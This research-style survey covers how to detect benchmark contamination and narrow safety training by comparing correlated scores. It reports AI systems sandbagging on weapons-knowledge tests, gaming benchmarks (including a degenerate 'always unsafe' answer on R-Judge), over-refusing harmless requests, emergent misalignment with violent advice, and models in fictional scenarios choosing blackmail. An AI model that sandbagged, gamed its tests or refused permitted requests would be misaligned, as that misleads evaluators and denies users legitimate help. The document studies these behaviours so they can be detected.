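Epoch also combines benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the model behind it, which closely resembles the two-parameter IRT curve but applies to whole benchmarks:

score = σ(α(C − D)).

C is now the model's capability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. The paper estimates C at 2.65 for GPT-5 and 1.77 for the older GPT-4o. On an invented benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 2, their expected scores would be 79% and 39%. If GPT-4o scored 70%, its residual would be +31 points. For the current index, Epoch AI publishes a curve for each benchmark that converts an index value into an expected score.

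The 2025 fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. It works despite the missing scores because two models with no benchmark in common can be linked by a third that shares benchmarks with each.

Ho and colleagues compared the fitted scores with the real ones. The fitted scores explained 71% of the variance on average for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. The standard deviation of the remaining errors is therefore 54% and 44%, respectively, of the standard deviation of the benchmark's scores. These figures somewhat overstate how well the formula predicts a score, because each score helped determine the capability estimate used to predict it. An auditor would leave the suspect score out of that estimate.

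### Predicting scores that the method has not seen

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, held out scores from a matrix of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. They built the matrix from public sources, which filled 23.3% of its cells. They wanted to save money on testing, but their method also gives an expected score for each cell.

The method converts percentages to log-odds, so that a gain from 98% to 99% counts for far more than one from 50% to 51%. It then predicts each score by adding an overall average, an adjustment for how strong the model is, an adjustment for how easy the benchmark is, and a correction built from two numbers per model and two per benchmark. Using two numbers for each gave the lowest error on hidden scores, and using more increased the error, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe the matrix as having an effective rank of 2.

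With half of each model's scores hidden, the median prediction error was 4.6 percentage points. An auditor cares more about the largest errors than the median, because large errors on ordinary models cause false alarms. If the errors followed a normal curve, one ordinary score in a hundred would miss its prediction by about 18 points or more. The real errors have a heavier tail, and they vary about fortyfold from the easiest model to predict to the hardest.

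A harder test simulated the arrival of a new model. For each of 27 models, the method learned only from models released earlier, plus a few revealed scores from the new model. The median error was 9.2 points with one revealed score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. However, the calculation counted each revealed score as an error of zero. For a model with 25 scores, ten revealed ones would make up 40% of the errors, so the median error on the hidden scores must be larger than 2.6.

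Predictions of a model's scores depend on having a similar model in the data. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed every model whose scores had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the target's, the errors grew. Removing only the models from the same developer had no clear effect, so the useful similar model often comes from a different developer. They conclude that the method can't reliably predict a model's scores when the data contains no similar model.

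This complicates detection, because expected scores are least reliable for the most unusual models. A large residual could mean that someone tampered with the result, or only that the data included no similar model. An auditor can partly separate the two by looking for models with similar scores on benchmarks that aren't under suspicion. If there are several and the model departs from all of them on one test, the residual is stronger evidence of tampering. It also helps to know in advance which predictions are weak. Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained a second predictor to estimate the error in each cell, and in the fifth of cells with the lowest estimated error, the median error was 1.8 points.

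### Why the published figures disagree

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first principal component of its data explains only about half the variance. Other analyses put the share much higher. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, which tests every model with the same procedure. Zhu kept the 96 model configurations (each one model at one reasoning setting) that had all twelve scores. The average rank correlation between scores was 0.79, and the first component explained 79% of the variance.

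| Source | Scores analyzed | Missing scores | First component |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 base models, 8 benchmarks | Under 1%, filled by estimate | Nearly 80% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | None | 90% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 42 models, 4 benchmarks | None | 90% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 11 models, 7 benchmarks | None | 78% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | None | 79% |
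| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores, benchmarks from 2023 on | Many, filled by estimate | About 50% |

Part of the difference comes from the choice of benchmarks. Krakauer's five are all question-answering, mathematics or coding tests, and nearly every developer reports them. Epoch's set also includes tests of operating a computer, watching video and playing a factory-building game. If each benchmark counted equally, a first component that explained half the variance would imply an average correlation a little below 0.5, well under the 0.73 that Epoch found for benchmarks with enough models in common.

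Missing data also affect these results. Epoch required only five shared models to correlate a pair of benchmarks. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would reach a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. For the component analysis, Epoch filled each gap with a weighted average from the five most similar models, which tends to smooth away the quirks an auditor is looking for. Filling gaps with a two-factor method distorts the data more, because the completed matrix will look two-dimensional whatever the missing scores would have been. Zeng and Papailiopoulos avoided this problem by measuring variance only in blocks of the matrix with no gaps.

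Scores also vary with how the test is run. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that the same model's score can change by 1 to 3 points between runs, and by more than 5 points when the software that runs the test changes. Public score collections combine results from different testing procedures, so a residual of 5 points in such data is weak evidence of anything about the model.

### What remains among models of the same age

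The range of release dates has the largest effect on how closely scores appear to move together. A 2025 model beats a 2019 model at practically everything, so almost any two benchmarks that test both will rank them the same way. Epoch AI warns that this raises the correlations of benchmarks such as METR Time Horizons, which measures the length of task a model can complete, even though current models differ on it.

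Krakauer estimated how much of each benchmark's variance a straight-line trend in release date could explain. The estimates ranged from 47% for grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) to 72% for graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond). If the trend explained 60% of the variance on each of two benchmarks, their scores would have a correlation of 0.6 across all the models, even if nothing else connected them.

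After Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first component's share of variance fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation among the five benchmarks was 0.71. Zhu made a similar adjustment but measured the first factor's share of common variance, which is the variance that benchmarks share with one another. That share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though with 96 configurations the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no drop at all. Scores still moved together after the adjustment in both analyses, so the trend over time doesn't fully explain the general factor.

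A wide date range raises the correlation without making predictions much more precise. Suppose that scores for models of the same age have a standard deviation of 10 points on each of two benchmarks and a correlation of 0.71 between them, and that the date trend explains 60% of the total variance on each.

| | Models of all dates | Models of one date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard deviation of scores | 15.8 points | 10 points |
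| Correlation | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Standard deviation of the residual | 7.4 points | 7.0 points |

The typical residual is about 7 points whether the correlation is 0.88 or 0.71, although the higher figure makes the method look much more precise. Contamination that adds 10 points to a score would put it only 1.4 standard deviations from the prediction, which wouldn't stand out. It is therefore more useful for an auditor to compare the residual, in points, with the size of the effect in question.

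Correlations also differ between periods. Krakauer found an average correlation among four benchmarks of 0.90 for models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 0.73 for those released from April to September 2024, and 0.43 for later ones. The groups had only eight, seven and four models, so this is very weak evidence of a decline. Specialization could cause a decline, but so could old benchmarks on which all strong models score near the maximum, leaving only noise to separate them.

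Some pairs of benchmarks remain strongly correlated after the date adjustment. The correlation was 0.90 between GSM8K and the coding test HumanEval, and 0.86 between competition mathematics (MATH) and GPQA Diamond, but only 0.47 between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. A high GPQA Diamond score is therefore much more unusual alongside a mediocre MATH score than alongside a mediocre GSM8K score. MATH and GSM8K both test mathematics, so a benchmark's subject is a poor guide to which scores move together.

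Krakauer also subtracted the first component and found that the remaining correlations were mostly negative, with an average of −0.24. This is mainly a result of the arithmetic, not a trade-off between skills. Subtracting a roughly equal-weighted average makes each model's remaining scores nearly cancel, which for five benchmarks forces an average correlation of about −0.25. The same two close pairs are more informative because their correlations stayed strongly positive despite this effect, at 0.59 for MATH and GPQA Diamond and 0.53 for GSM8K and HumanEval.

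### Honest specialists

Epoch AI's second component is the clearest example of a legitimate departure from the general factor. It puts positive weight on tests in which a model acts as an agent, such as by doing office work or operating a computer, and negative weight on tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness" and attributed it to Anthropic's known priorities. The component was only borderline significant compared with components from random data.

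Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in the residuals of the capabilities index. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images as well as text, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimize for different things.

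Contamination would produce a residual like Claude's on SWE-bench Verified. But successive Claude releases show the same strength on several other agentic tests, which memorizing the answers to one benchmark should not cause. This makes contamination less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a company could produce the same pattern by training every release on close imitations of several popular agentic tests.

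The second dimension also differs between datasets. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's matrix, several Claude models are again near one end, but the benchmarks divide differently, with coding and long documents on one side and competition mathematics and web search on the other. An auditor who corrects for the second ability found in one dataset may be correcting for a peculiarity of that dataset.

### Deep or contingent

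Why one dimension explains so much is an open question, and the answer affects how much a broken correlation can prove. Epoch describes two possibilities. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the "contingent" world, many separate abilities each take their own work to improve, and scores rise together because customers want models that do everything and developers pay to improve every ability.

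If benchmark scores move together because of how models work, a broken correlation would be strong evidence of targeted training. Improvements made without such training would raise every score, so a large gain on a single mathematics test would be hard to explain unless the model had trained on that test or something very like it. The relation between benchmarks would also probably hold for the next generation of models.

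If the correlations are contingent, they reflect what developers chose to spend money on. A company that stopped investing in mathematics would produce a model with an unusual but legitimate score profile. If the whole industry changed its priorities, older reference models would give the wrong expectation for new ones. Ordinary development would also be harder to distinguish from targeted training, because every ability would come from training aimed at that kind of task.

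Epoch acknowledges that benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds. It treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent one, since Anthropic's investment in agentic coding did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Heavy spending on specialized training data is also evidence for it, though developers might buy such data even if the benefits spread widely. Epoch suggests testing whether scores on an uncontaminated benchmark of some unusual skill still follow the general factor. Outsiders would struggle to design this test because they don't know what the models saw in training, and so can't tell which skills are unusual for them.

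*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compares how models rank on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA. The two rankings differ noticeably when the models are tested directly. They become much more alike after each model has adapted to the task by reinforcement learning, without a training set. This suggests that the direct scores reflect both a shared mathematical ability and each model's preparation for the task, and that unequal preparation had obscured the shared ability. Both benchmarks are mathematical, so the result doesn't show that one ability also governs coding or vision.

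Size is another possible common cause. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analyzed 4,395 open models on 19 reasoning tasks. Controlling for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, lowered the average rank correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns concludes that the apparent general ability is largely a stand-in for scale. An auditor should then compare a model with others of similar size, but companies seldom publish the sizes of their leading models, so Zhu used release date instead.

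### Allowing for more than one ability

If ordinary models differ in several ways, a statistical model with several abilities might predict their scores better. Zhu tested this by predicting each model's score on four benchmarks of professional and agentic work from its other eleven scores. A simple average accounted for 77% of the variance, and three factors accounted for 81%. The typical error fell from 0.47 to 0.43 standard deviations of the benchmark. Prediction methods built on decision trees gave the opposite result, although they were less accurate overall. The extra factors therefore seem to contain a little real information.

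Zhu also tested whether those four benchmarks formed a factor of their own, and they did not by the rule fixed before the analysis. The two results are compatible because a group of benchmarks can have too little in common to stand out as a separate ability but enough to improve a prediction slightly.

In Kearns's alternative, size influences several abilities, which determine the scores. A conventional analysis had found one factor that explained 72% of the shared variance, whereas the three largest factors in the new model explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns attributes this change to the inclusion of size, but a version without size that used the same log-odds transformation of the scores had almost the same three factors. The choice of scale for the scores therefore seems to explain most of the change. The new model's predictions for tasks left out of the fit were better on average than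 those from principal components, but the difference was well within what chance could produce.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) fitted six possible structures to the answers that more than 4,000 open models gave to individual benchmark items. The structure that best predicted held-out answers had a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. This suggests that each benchmark has something systematic that the others don't share, such as a format or a narrow skill. A model can be good at it without targeted training, yet its scores would look much like those of a model trained for that benchmark.

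Hardy and colleagues also caution that the 4,000 entries are not all independent models. Many are modified, merged or compressed copies of a few originals. Counting each copy as a separate model makes estimates look more precise than they are and biases the apparent norm toward the most copied model families.

Data on leading models are too sparse to support a much more detailed analysis. An extension of the Epoch index to four abilities used a table of scores with only 6% of its cells filled, or about six scores for the average test-taker. Repeated fits settled on different sets of abilities until the analysts added assumptions, such as that each new release in a product line probably improves on the last. Even then, four in ten runs ended in a second solution. Estimating four abilities from six scores leaves little data for detecting that a model is unusual.

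Adding more abilities to the fit can also hide targeted training. If three models from one company had all trained on the same two agentic tests, a flexible enough fit would attribute their raised scores to an agentic ability, and all three residuals would shrink toward zero.

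## Safety scores: their correlations and what narrow safety training does to them

Safety benchmarks don't share a general factor the way capability benchmarks do. Some pairs of safety scores correlate closely enough that a mismatch would stand out, but many are nearly unrelated, and a few are negatively correlated. An auditor's chance of detecting narrow safety fine-tuning therefore depends on which benchmark the developer trained for and which others the auditor can compare it with.

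### Three factors in eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from 192 chat models to 5,255 items in eight safety benchmarks. In five of these, including AdvBench and HarmBench, models score higher by refusing harmful requests. In OR-Bench-Hard, they score higher by answering harmless requests that look harmful. Health-ORSC covers medical requests whose harm depends on context, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

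The team fitted an IRT model to each benchmark separately, which gave each AI model eight ability estimates. "Ability" here means only a tendency to give the responses that the benchmark rewards. The team then used factor analysis on the 134 models with complete data to look for a few hidden quantities that could account for the correlations among the eight estimates. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The typical prediction error for a benchmark would be about 73% of its standard deviation with one factor and about 48% with three.

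| Factor | Benchmarks | Correlations between them | What scores the answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in reverse, OR-Bench-Hard | 0.89 for HarmBench and SORRY-Bench; −0.67 to −0.77 for each of these with OR-Bench-Hard | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | 0.52 | A text-similarity measure; a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | 0.58 | Text matching |

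Refusal strictness is a model's readiness to refuse, whether or not refusal is appropriate. A strict model does well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench but badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. The truthfulness factor is almost uncorrelated with strictness (0.01). The contextual harm factor has a correlation of 0.65 with strictness, but its benchmarks don't show the same trade-off with over-refusal.

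The factor names are the team's own summaries and don't fit perfectly. For example, Do-Not-Answer tests refusal but falls under the same factor as TruthfulQA. The factors also line up with the scoring methods in the last column, so they may partly reflect how each benchmark is scored. The number of factors is uncertain too. One version of a standard test for how many factors to keep supported three, and another supported two. A separate analysis of the individual items also favored two by one criterion. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are confident only that there are at least two.

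These differences affect how easily an auditor can detect targeted training. SORRY-Bench scores predict HarmBench scores with an error of about 46% of HarmBench's standard deviation, so training that raised only a model's HarmBench score by one standard deviation would leave a residual 2.2 times the usual size. Health-ORSC scores predict AdvBench scores with an error of about 81%, so an equivalent gain on AdvBench alone would leave a residual only 1.2 times the usual size. Adding the refusal benchmarks would improve the AdvBench prediction somewhat, but a model that had memorized AdvBench would still be much harder to detect than one that had memorized HarmBench.

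Averaging all eight scores would be worse still. The mean correlation between pairs is 0.10, because negative correlations between opposing benchmarks partly cancel the positive ones. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score raises the mean correlation among the three refusal benchmarks from −0.18 to +0.78. An auditor who wants a single expected score for refusal therefore has to align the scores' directions first.

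### Predicting safety from capability

Capability scores might help predict safety scores. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured this relation in *Safetywashing* because they worried that companies could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, a practice they call "safetywashing".

Their method has three steps. They put the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks into a score matrix B and standardized each column. They then found the first principal component, PC₁, and gave each model i the score

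capability_i = (B · PC₁)_i.

Finally, they oriented every safety score so that higher meant safer and calculated its rank correlation with this capability score. The first component explained 71% of the variance in the chat models' capability scores.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | +0.82 |
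| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resists prompts designed to get around refusals | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely correlated with capability. They recommend designing benchmarks that are not, since a high score on those is better evidence of work on safety. But the correlated benchmarks are more useful for finding odd profiles, because capability predicts their scores more accurately. If the rank correlations are treated as ordinary ones, capability predicts TruthfulQA scores with an error of about 58% of their standard deviation. For a jailbreak test with a correlation of −0.31, the error is 95%, so knowing a model's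 capability hardly helps predict its score.

A strong negative correlation is as useful as a positive one. Capable models usually know more about biological weapons, so a capable model that does badly on questions about them has a large residual. The developer may have removed the knowledge as a legitimate safeguard, or the model may be sandbagging.

These figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, and results from later studies vary. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are to take dangerous actions as agents, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a widely used measure of general capability.

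*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared scores on nine safety benchmarks from the *Safetywashing* analysis that were less dependent on capability. Most had very low correlations with one another, so they were poor predictors of each other. The three jailbreak tests were more strongly correlated, and all three measure whether a model will give in to a harmful request.

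### Tests with the same name

A shared label is weak evidence that two safety benchmarks will rank models similarly. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. They grouped these by the concept each was meant to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal. Capability benchmarks within a group ranked the models consistently, but many correlations among benchmarks of refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content were close to zero or negative.

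A shared scoring format predicted the correlation between two benchmarks better than a shared concept did. Desai and colleagues regressed the correlation between each pair of benchmarks on whether the pair shared a concept and whether it shared a format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by a language model. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. For example, one multiple-choice test of refusal grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the free-answer tests of refusal.

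A change in a model's answering style can move several scores together. AdvBench and Health-ORSC both rely on text matching, so a stock refusal phrase learned from AdvBench might change both scores. The auditor would then see two related scores move together, which would also happen if the model had become more cautious in general.

Sound benchmarks can still correlate weakly. Desai and colleagues note that many safety concepts may have several distinct parts. A model can treat one demographic group fairly and another unfairly, so two sound tests of bias would disagree about it if each covered a different group. But when tests disagree in this way about ordinary models, there is little correlation for targeted training to break.

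### A trade-off that disappeared

Small samples can make safety scores look more regular than they are. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reran four agent safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. The most instructive result came from two of them: AgentHarm, in which a model is given harmful tasks to carry out with tools, and R-Judge, in which the model decides whether records of other agents' actions are safe.

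Across 18 models, scores on the two benchmarks were almost uncorrelated, with a rank correlation of +0.02. The correlation had been −0.64 among the first seven models, where those that completed fewer harmful tasks tended to be worse at recognizing harmless records as harmless. That earlier pattern looked like the agent version of the trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

Wang and colleagues then drew random sets of seven from the 18 models. A quarter of these sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, so the original result could have come from the choice of models alone. The correlation across all 18 models was also unstable, ranging from −0.22 to +0.39 when one developer's models were left out at a time. An auditor who had used the original seven models as a reference group would have expected a trade-off, and might have flagged a model for doing well on both tests.

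Across the three benchmarks with wide coverage, the median correlation was 0.22, which reduces the prediction error by only about 2%. In the original panel of 21 models, more capable models were more likely to blackmail or leak information in fictional scenarios, and the correlation between capability and good behavior was −0.44. It weakened to −0.16 in an expanded panel of 40 models, though the change was well within the uncertainty.

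The correlation between AgentHarm safety and resistance to jailbreaks held up better. After adjusting for general knowledge, it was 0.72 across 19 models, with a wide 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests score compliance with harmful requests, so this correlation is similar to the close match between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores, but it involves a test of agents.

Some scores are also easy to misread. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can look safe because it is incompetent. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 but recognized only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless. R-Judge's headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. If a share π of the records is unsafe, answering "unsafe" every time gives

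F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

With 52.7% of the records unsafe, a model that answers "unsafe" every time scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 real models. A developer could train a model to do this and get an ordinary headline score. Checking the harmless records would reveal the problem without any comparison with other benchmarks, because the model would get all of them wrong.

### What narrow safety training should look like

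The trade-off between refusal and over-refusal is more dependable in single-request tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found this strong inverse relation in their data, and so did Desai and colleagues, so there is a correlation that narrow training could disturb.

Suppose a model starts at the average on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, and further training raises its HarmBench score by 1.5 standard deviations. The invented scores below show how the other two might change. The residuals assume a correlation of 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench and −0.7 between HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard. Each score is in standard deviations of its benchmark, and each residual is in standard deviations of that residual.

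| What the model learned | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | OR-Bench-Hard | HarmBench residual, given SORRY-Bench | OR-Bench-Hard residual, given HarmBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To refuse more of everything | +1.5 | +1.3 | −1.1 | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| To refuse HarmBench's requests only | +1.5 | 0 | 0 | +3.3 | +1.5 |
| To distinguish harmful from harmless requests | +1.5 | +1.3 | +1.0 | +0.8 | +2.9 |
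| The right responses to HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard only | +1.5 | 0 | +1.0 | +3.3 | +2.9 |

Indiscriminate refusal does not break the correlations among scores. The model refuses more harmful requests and more harmless ones, as a stricter ordinary model would, so both residuals are small. A developer could advertise the HarmBench score as a safety improvement, and a test based on broken correlations would not detect the indiscriminate refusal. Readers would have to check the OR-Bench-Hard score, which would be low, to see that the model also refuses more harmless requests.

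The model that learned to distinguish harmful from harmless requests has a large residual because it avoids the usual trade-off. Safety researchers are trying to avoid that trade-off, and the better they succeed, the more anomalous the model looks. A model that learned the right responses to two particular benchmarks has the same OR-Bench-Hard residual, so that residual can't distinguish real progress from training for the test.

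A model trained to do well on HarmBench should also improve on SORRY-Bench, a second test of the same behavior, if it has learned to recognize harmful requests, but not if it has learned only HarmBench's requests. Ordinary models' scores on the two benchmarks nearly duplicate each other, so a gap between them can be a sign of narrow training, as long as the developer has trained for only one. Training on both would remove this signal too.

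The residuals in the table may also be too optimistic because the 192 models vary so widely, ranging from one billion to about a trillion parameters and coming from dozens of developers. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores could be less correlated among a few leading models of similar age, just as capability scores were less correlated once analysts removed the trend over time.

### Refusal training that spreads

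*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on whether real training produces the profiles in the table. The researchers trained the open model Qwen3-8B to refuse one kind of request, for political manipulation and propaganda, using about 40,000 such requests. To get refusals in the model's own style, they instructed it to refuse each request and kept the responses that a second model classified as refusals. They tested the model before and after training, on politics and many other subjects.

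| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful political requests refused | 9.5% | 84.8% |
| Unsafe answers, averaged over HarmBench and two other general benchmarks | 26.3% | 0.1% |
| Harmless requests refused on XSTest | 2% | 74% |

The designers made the training as narrow as they could, using only political examples, yet the model almost stopped giving unsafe answers on general benchmarks. It also refused three-quarters of XSTest's harmless requests, which contain words or topics that sound dangerous. In the terms of the invented table, the model learned to refuse more requests of every kind.

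The HarmBench score of such a model would agree with its scores on other tests of harm, and the model would over-refuse, as the trade-off predicts. Its profile would still be unusually extreme, so a single score would reveal the fault more easily than a correlation would. In the panel that Wang and colleagues tested, refusal of the harmless XSTest requests ranged from 0% to 60%, although a different model judged the responses.

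López-Ávila and colleagues then tried to make the refusals more precise. They wrote pairs of requests on the same political topic, one harmful and one harmless, and added about 5,000 of the harmless ones to a version of the training set. On new pairs, refusal of harmless requests fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusal of harmful ones fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%. A modest amount of extra data therefore removed most of the trade-off.

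An earlier method they cite, ThinkSafe, trained the same model on many kinds of harmful requests. In its published results, the model gave unsafe answers an average of about 5.6% of the time on the three general benchmarks, down from about 26%, and refused only 1.2% of XSTest's harmless requests. An auditor who expected the usual trade-off would find these scores suspicious, although they came from ordinary safety training that did not target those benchmarks.

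The evidence covers only political requests, and most of it comes from one small model and one training setup. The training also transferred too widely, whereas the danger in narrow safety fine-tuning is that it might not transfer at all. The earlier AdvBench example, in which refusals don't carry over to requests in other forms, remains hypothetical.

Some evidence suggests that safety work can fail to transfer. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, cite experiments in which misbehaving models, after attempted repairs, passed standard evaluations but still misbehaved when the prompt contained certain cues. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini still refused many harmful requests after further training on a general set of instructions. However, some of the answers it did give were more toxic than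 before, including a death threat, and a test that only counts refusals would miss this.

### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also have broad effects when it teaches something bad. In the best-known experiment, a team trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

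*Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that neither control models trained on secure code nor those trained on insecure code that a user had requested for teaching purposes showed the effect, so training on insecure code was not enough to cause it. The paper also describes later work arguing that a general disposition to misbehave is more stable than a habit confined to one task, and easier for training to reach.

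The size of the effect depends on the test. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an experiment that trained Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice. The share of its open-ended answers that a judge considered misaligned rose from 0% to 40.7%, and its score on MASK, an honesty benchmark, fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The first change would be obvious in any comparison, but an honesty score of 46% might attract no attention unless someone had tested the model before training.

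Domingues and colleagues provide the most systematic data on how such effects spread. They trained eight open models separately on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, for 104 combinations. Before and after training, they used 3,202 test items to measure eight behaviors: abusive content, hostility to humanity, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy.

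Three features of the design make the changes easier to interpret:

- For 12 of the 13 datasets, they trained a second copy of the model on the same prompts with harmless answers. These copies showed almost no misalignment, so the prompts and the act of training were not responsible.
- They left out test items on the subject of the training. A model trained on insecure code, for example, got no credit or blame for requests to write malware.
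- They measured the models' capability and coherence, because a damaged model can give bad answers without having become malicious.

They also expressed each change relative to how far the behavior's rate could still move, because a behavior that is already common has less room to increase.

Domingues and colleagues' main finding is that trained models could differ greatly in which of the eight behaviors had become worse, even when their overall misalignment rates on an older, shorter test were within five percentage points of one another. Each combination had only one training run, so some of the differences between individual models may be due to chance.

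These results weaken the assumption that targeted training changes the tested behavior without affecting related ones. If all the behaviors became worse together, the model would look like an ordinary, less safe one. But they changed unevenly, so a model's profile of scores can contain information that its average does not. Comparing the model with its earlier version makes those changes visible. An outside auditor often has no earlier version to test and has to compare the model with other models, whose safety scores already differ for many legitimate reasons.

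Emergent misalignment also provides little direct evidence about the effects of training for good behavior. Training on harmful examples may push a model toward a general disposition, but training it to refuse benchmark prompts may not. The political refusal experiment suggests that refusal can spread just as widely, but it doesn't show whether honesty or fairness would.

### The missing test

There appears to be no published study that trains models narrowly for a safety benchmark and then tests whether their residuals reveal the training. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested their person-fit audit only on models following a prompt, not on models trained to feign caution. Desai and colleagues suggest that future work subtract the first principal component from each benchmark, but to learn what the benchmarks measure rather than to find suspicious models.

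Most of the materials for such a study already exist. Researchers could take several dozen open models and train one copy of each on HarmBench's requests, a second on a broad set of harmful requests, and a third on pairs of harmful and harmless requests. They could then score every copy on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, and calculate the residuals using a separate group of reference models. A useful detector would flag the first set of copies much more often than the other two. If it flagged the third set just as often, it would penalize models for refusing the right requests.

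## Experiments with planted contamination

Researchers have tested contamination detectors by deliberately training models on benchmark questions. They then know which scores are inflated, and by roughly how much, so they can check whether a detector finds the inflation. Comparing related scores works well in these tests, as long as the training has not also raised the score used for comparison. Experiments of this kind are missing for narrow safety training.

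### Defining contamination by its effect

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) started the performance-based approach with *ConStat*. They call a model contaminated if, relative to other models, it does significantly better on a benchmark than on a similar reference benchmark, whatever the cause. A model may therefore count as contaminated because its developer picked it from hundreds of versions for its benchmark score, even if no version trained on the questions. A model that saw the test questions but gained nothing from them does not count.

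They had two reasons for this choice. Training sets are now so large that some overlap with any public benchmark is almost certain, so overlap alone is weak evidence that a score is unreliable. Developers can also evade a search for exact questions by rewording them, whereas to get past a comparison of performance they would have to produce gains that carry over to the reference benchmark, which are closer to real ability.

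### The curve that links two benchmarks

Raw scores on two benchmarks aren't directly comparable, because one may be harder. In the paper's illustration, a model scores 72% on the original benchmark and 60% on the reference benchmark, a gap of 12 points. But the original is much harder, and a model that scores 60% on the reference benchmark would ordinarily score about 37% on the original. The excess is therefore 72 − 37 = 35 points, with a p-value of 0.01%.

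The 37% comes from a set of reference models. Let F_ref(s) be the share of them that score s or less on the reference benchmark, and let F be the same function for the original benchmark. The predicted score and the excess are

H(s) = F⁻¹(F_ref(s)) and δ = (score on the original) − H(score on the reference).

The method finds the suspect's percentile on the reference benchmark and looks up the score at that percentile on the original. With only 20 reference models, this would produce a step function, so Dekoninck and colleagues sort the models' scores on each benchmark separately, pair them by rank, and fit a smooth curve through the pairs. They also add an imaginary model that guesses at random to anchor the lower end of the curve.

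Sorting the two columns separately discards the information about which model got which score. This prevents noise in individual scores from flattening the curve, but it also means that the curve doesn't reflect how closely the benchmarks are correlated. Suppose a model is 1.5 standard deviations below average on the reference benchmark. An ordinary regression predicts −1.35 on the original if the correlation is 0.9, and −0.75 if it is 0.5. The ConStat curve predicts about −1.5 in both cases. With the weaker correlation, uncontaminated models with this reference score would therefore show an average excess of 0.75 standard deviations. To avoid this, the method needs a reference benchmark that ranks ordinary models in nearly the same order as the original.

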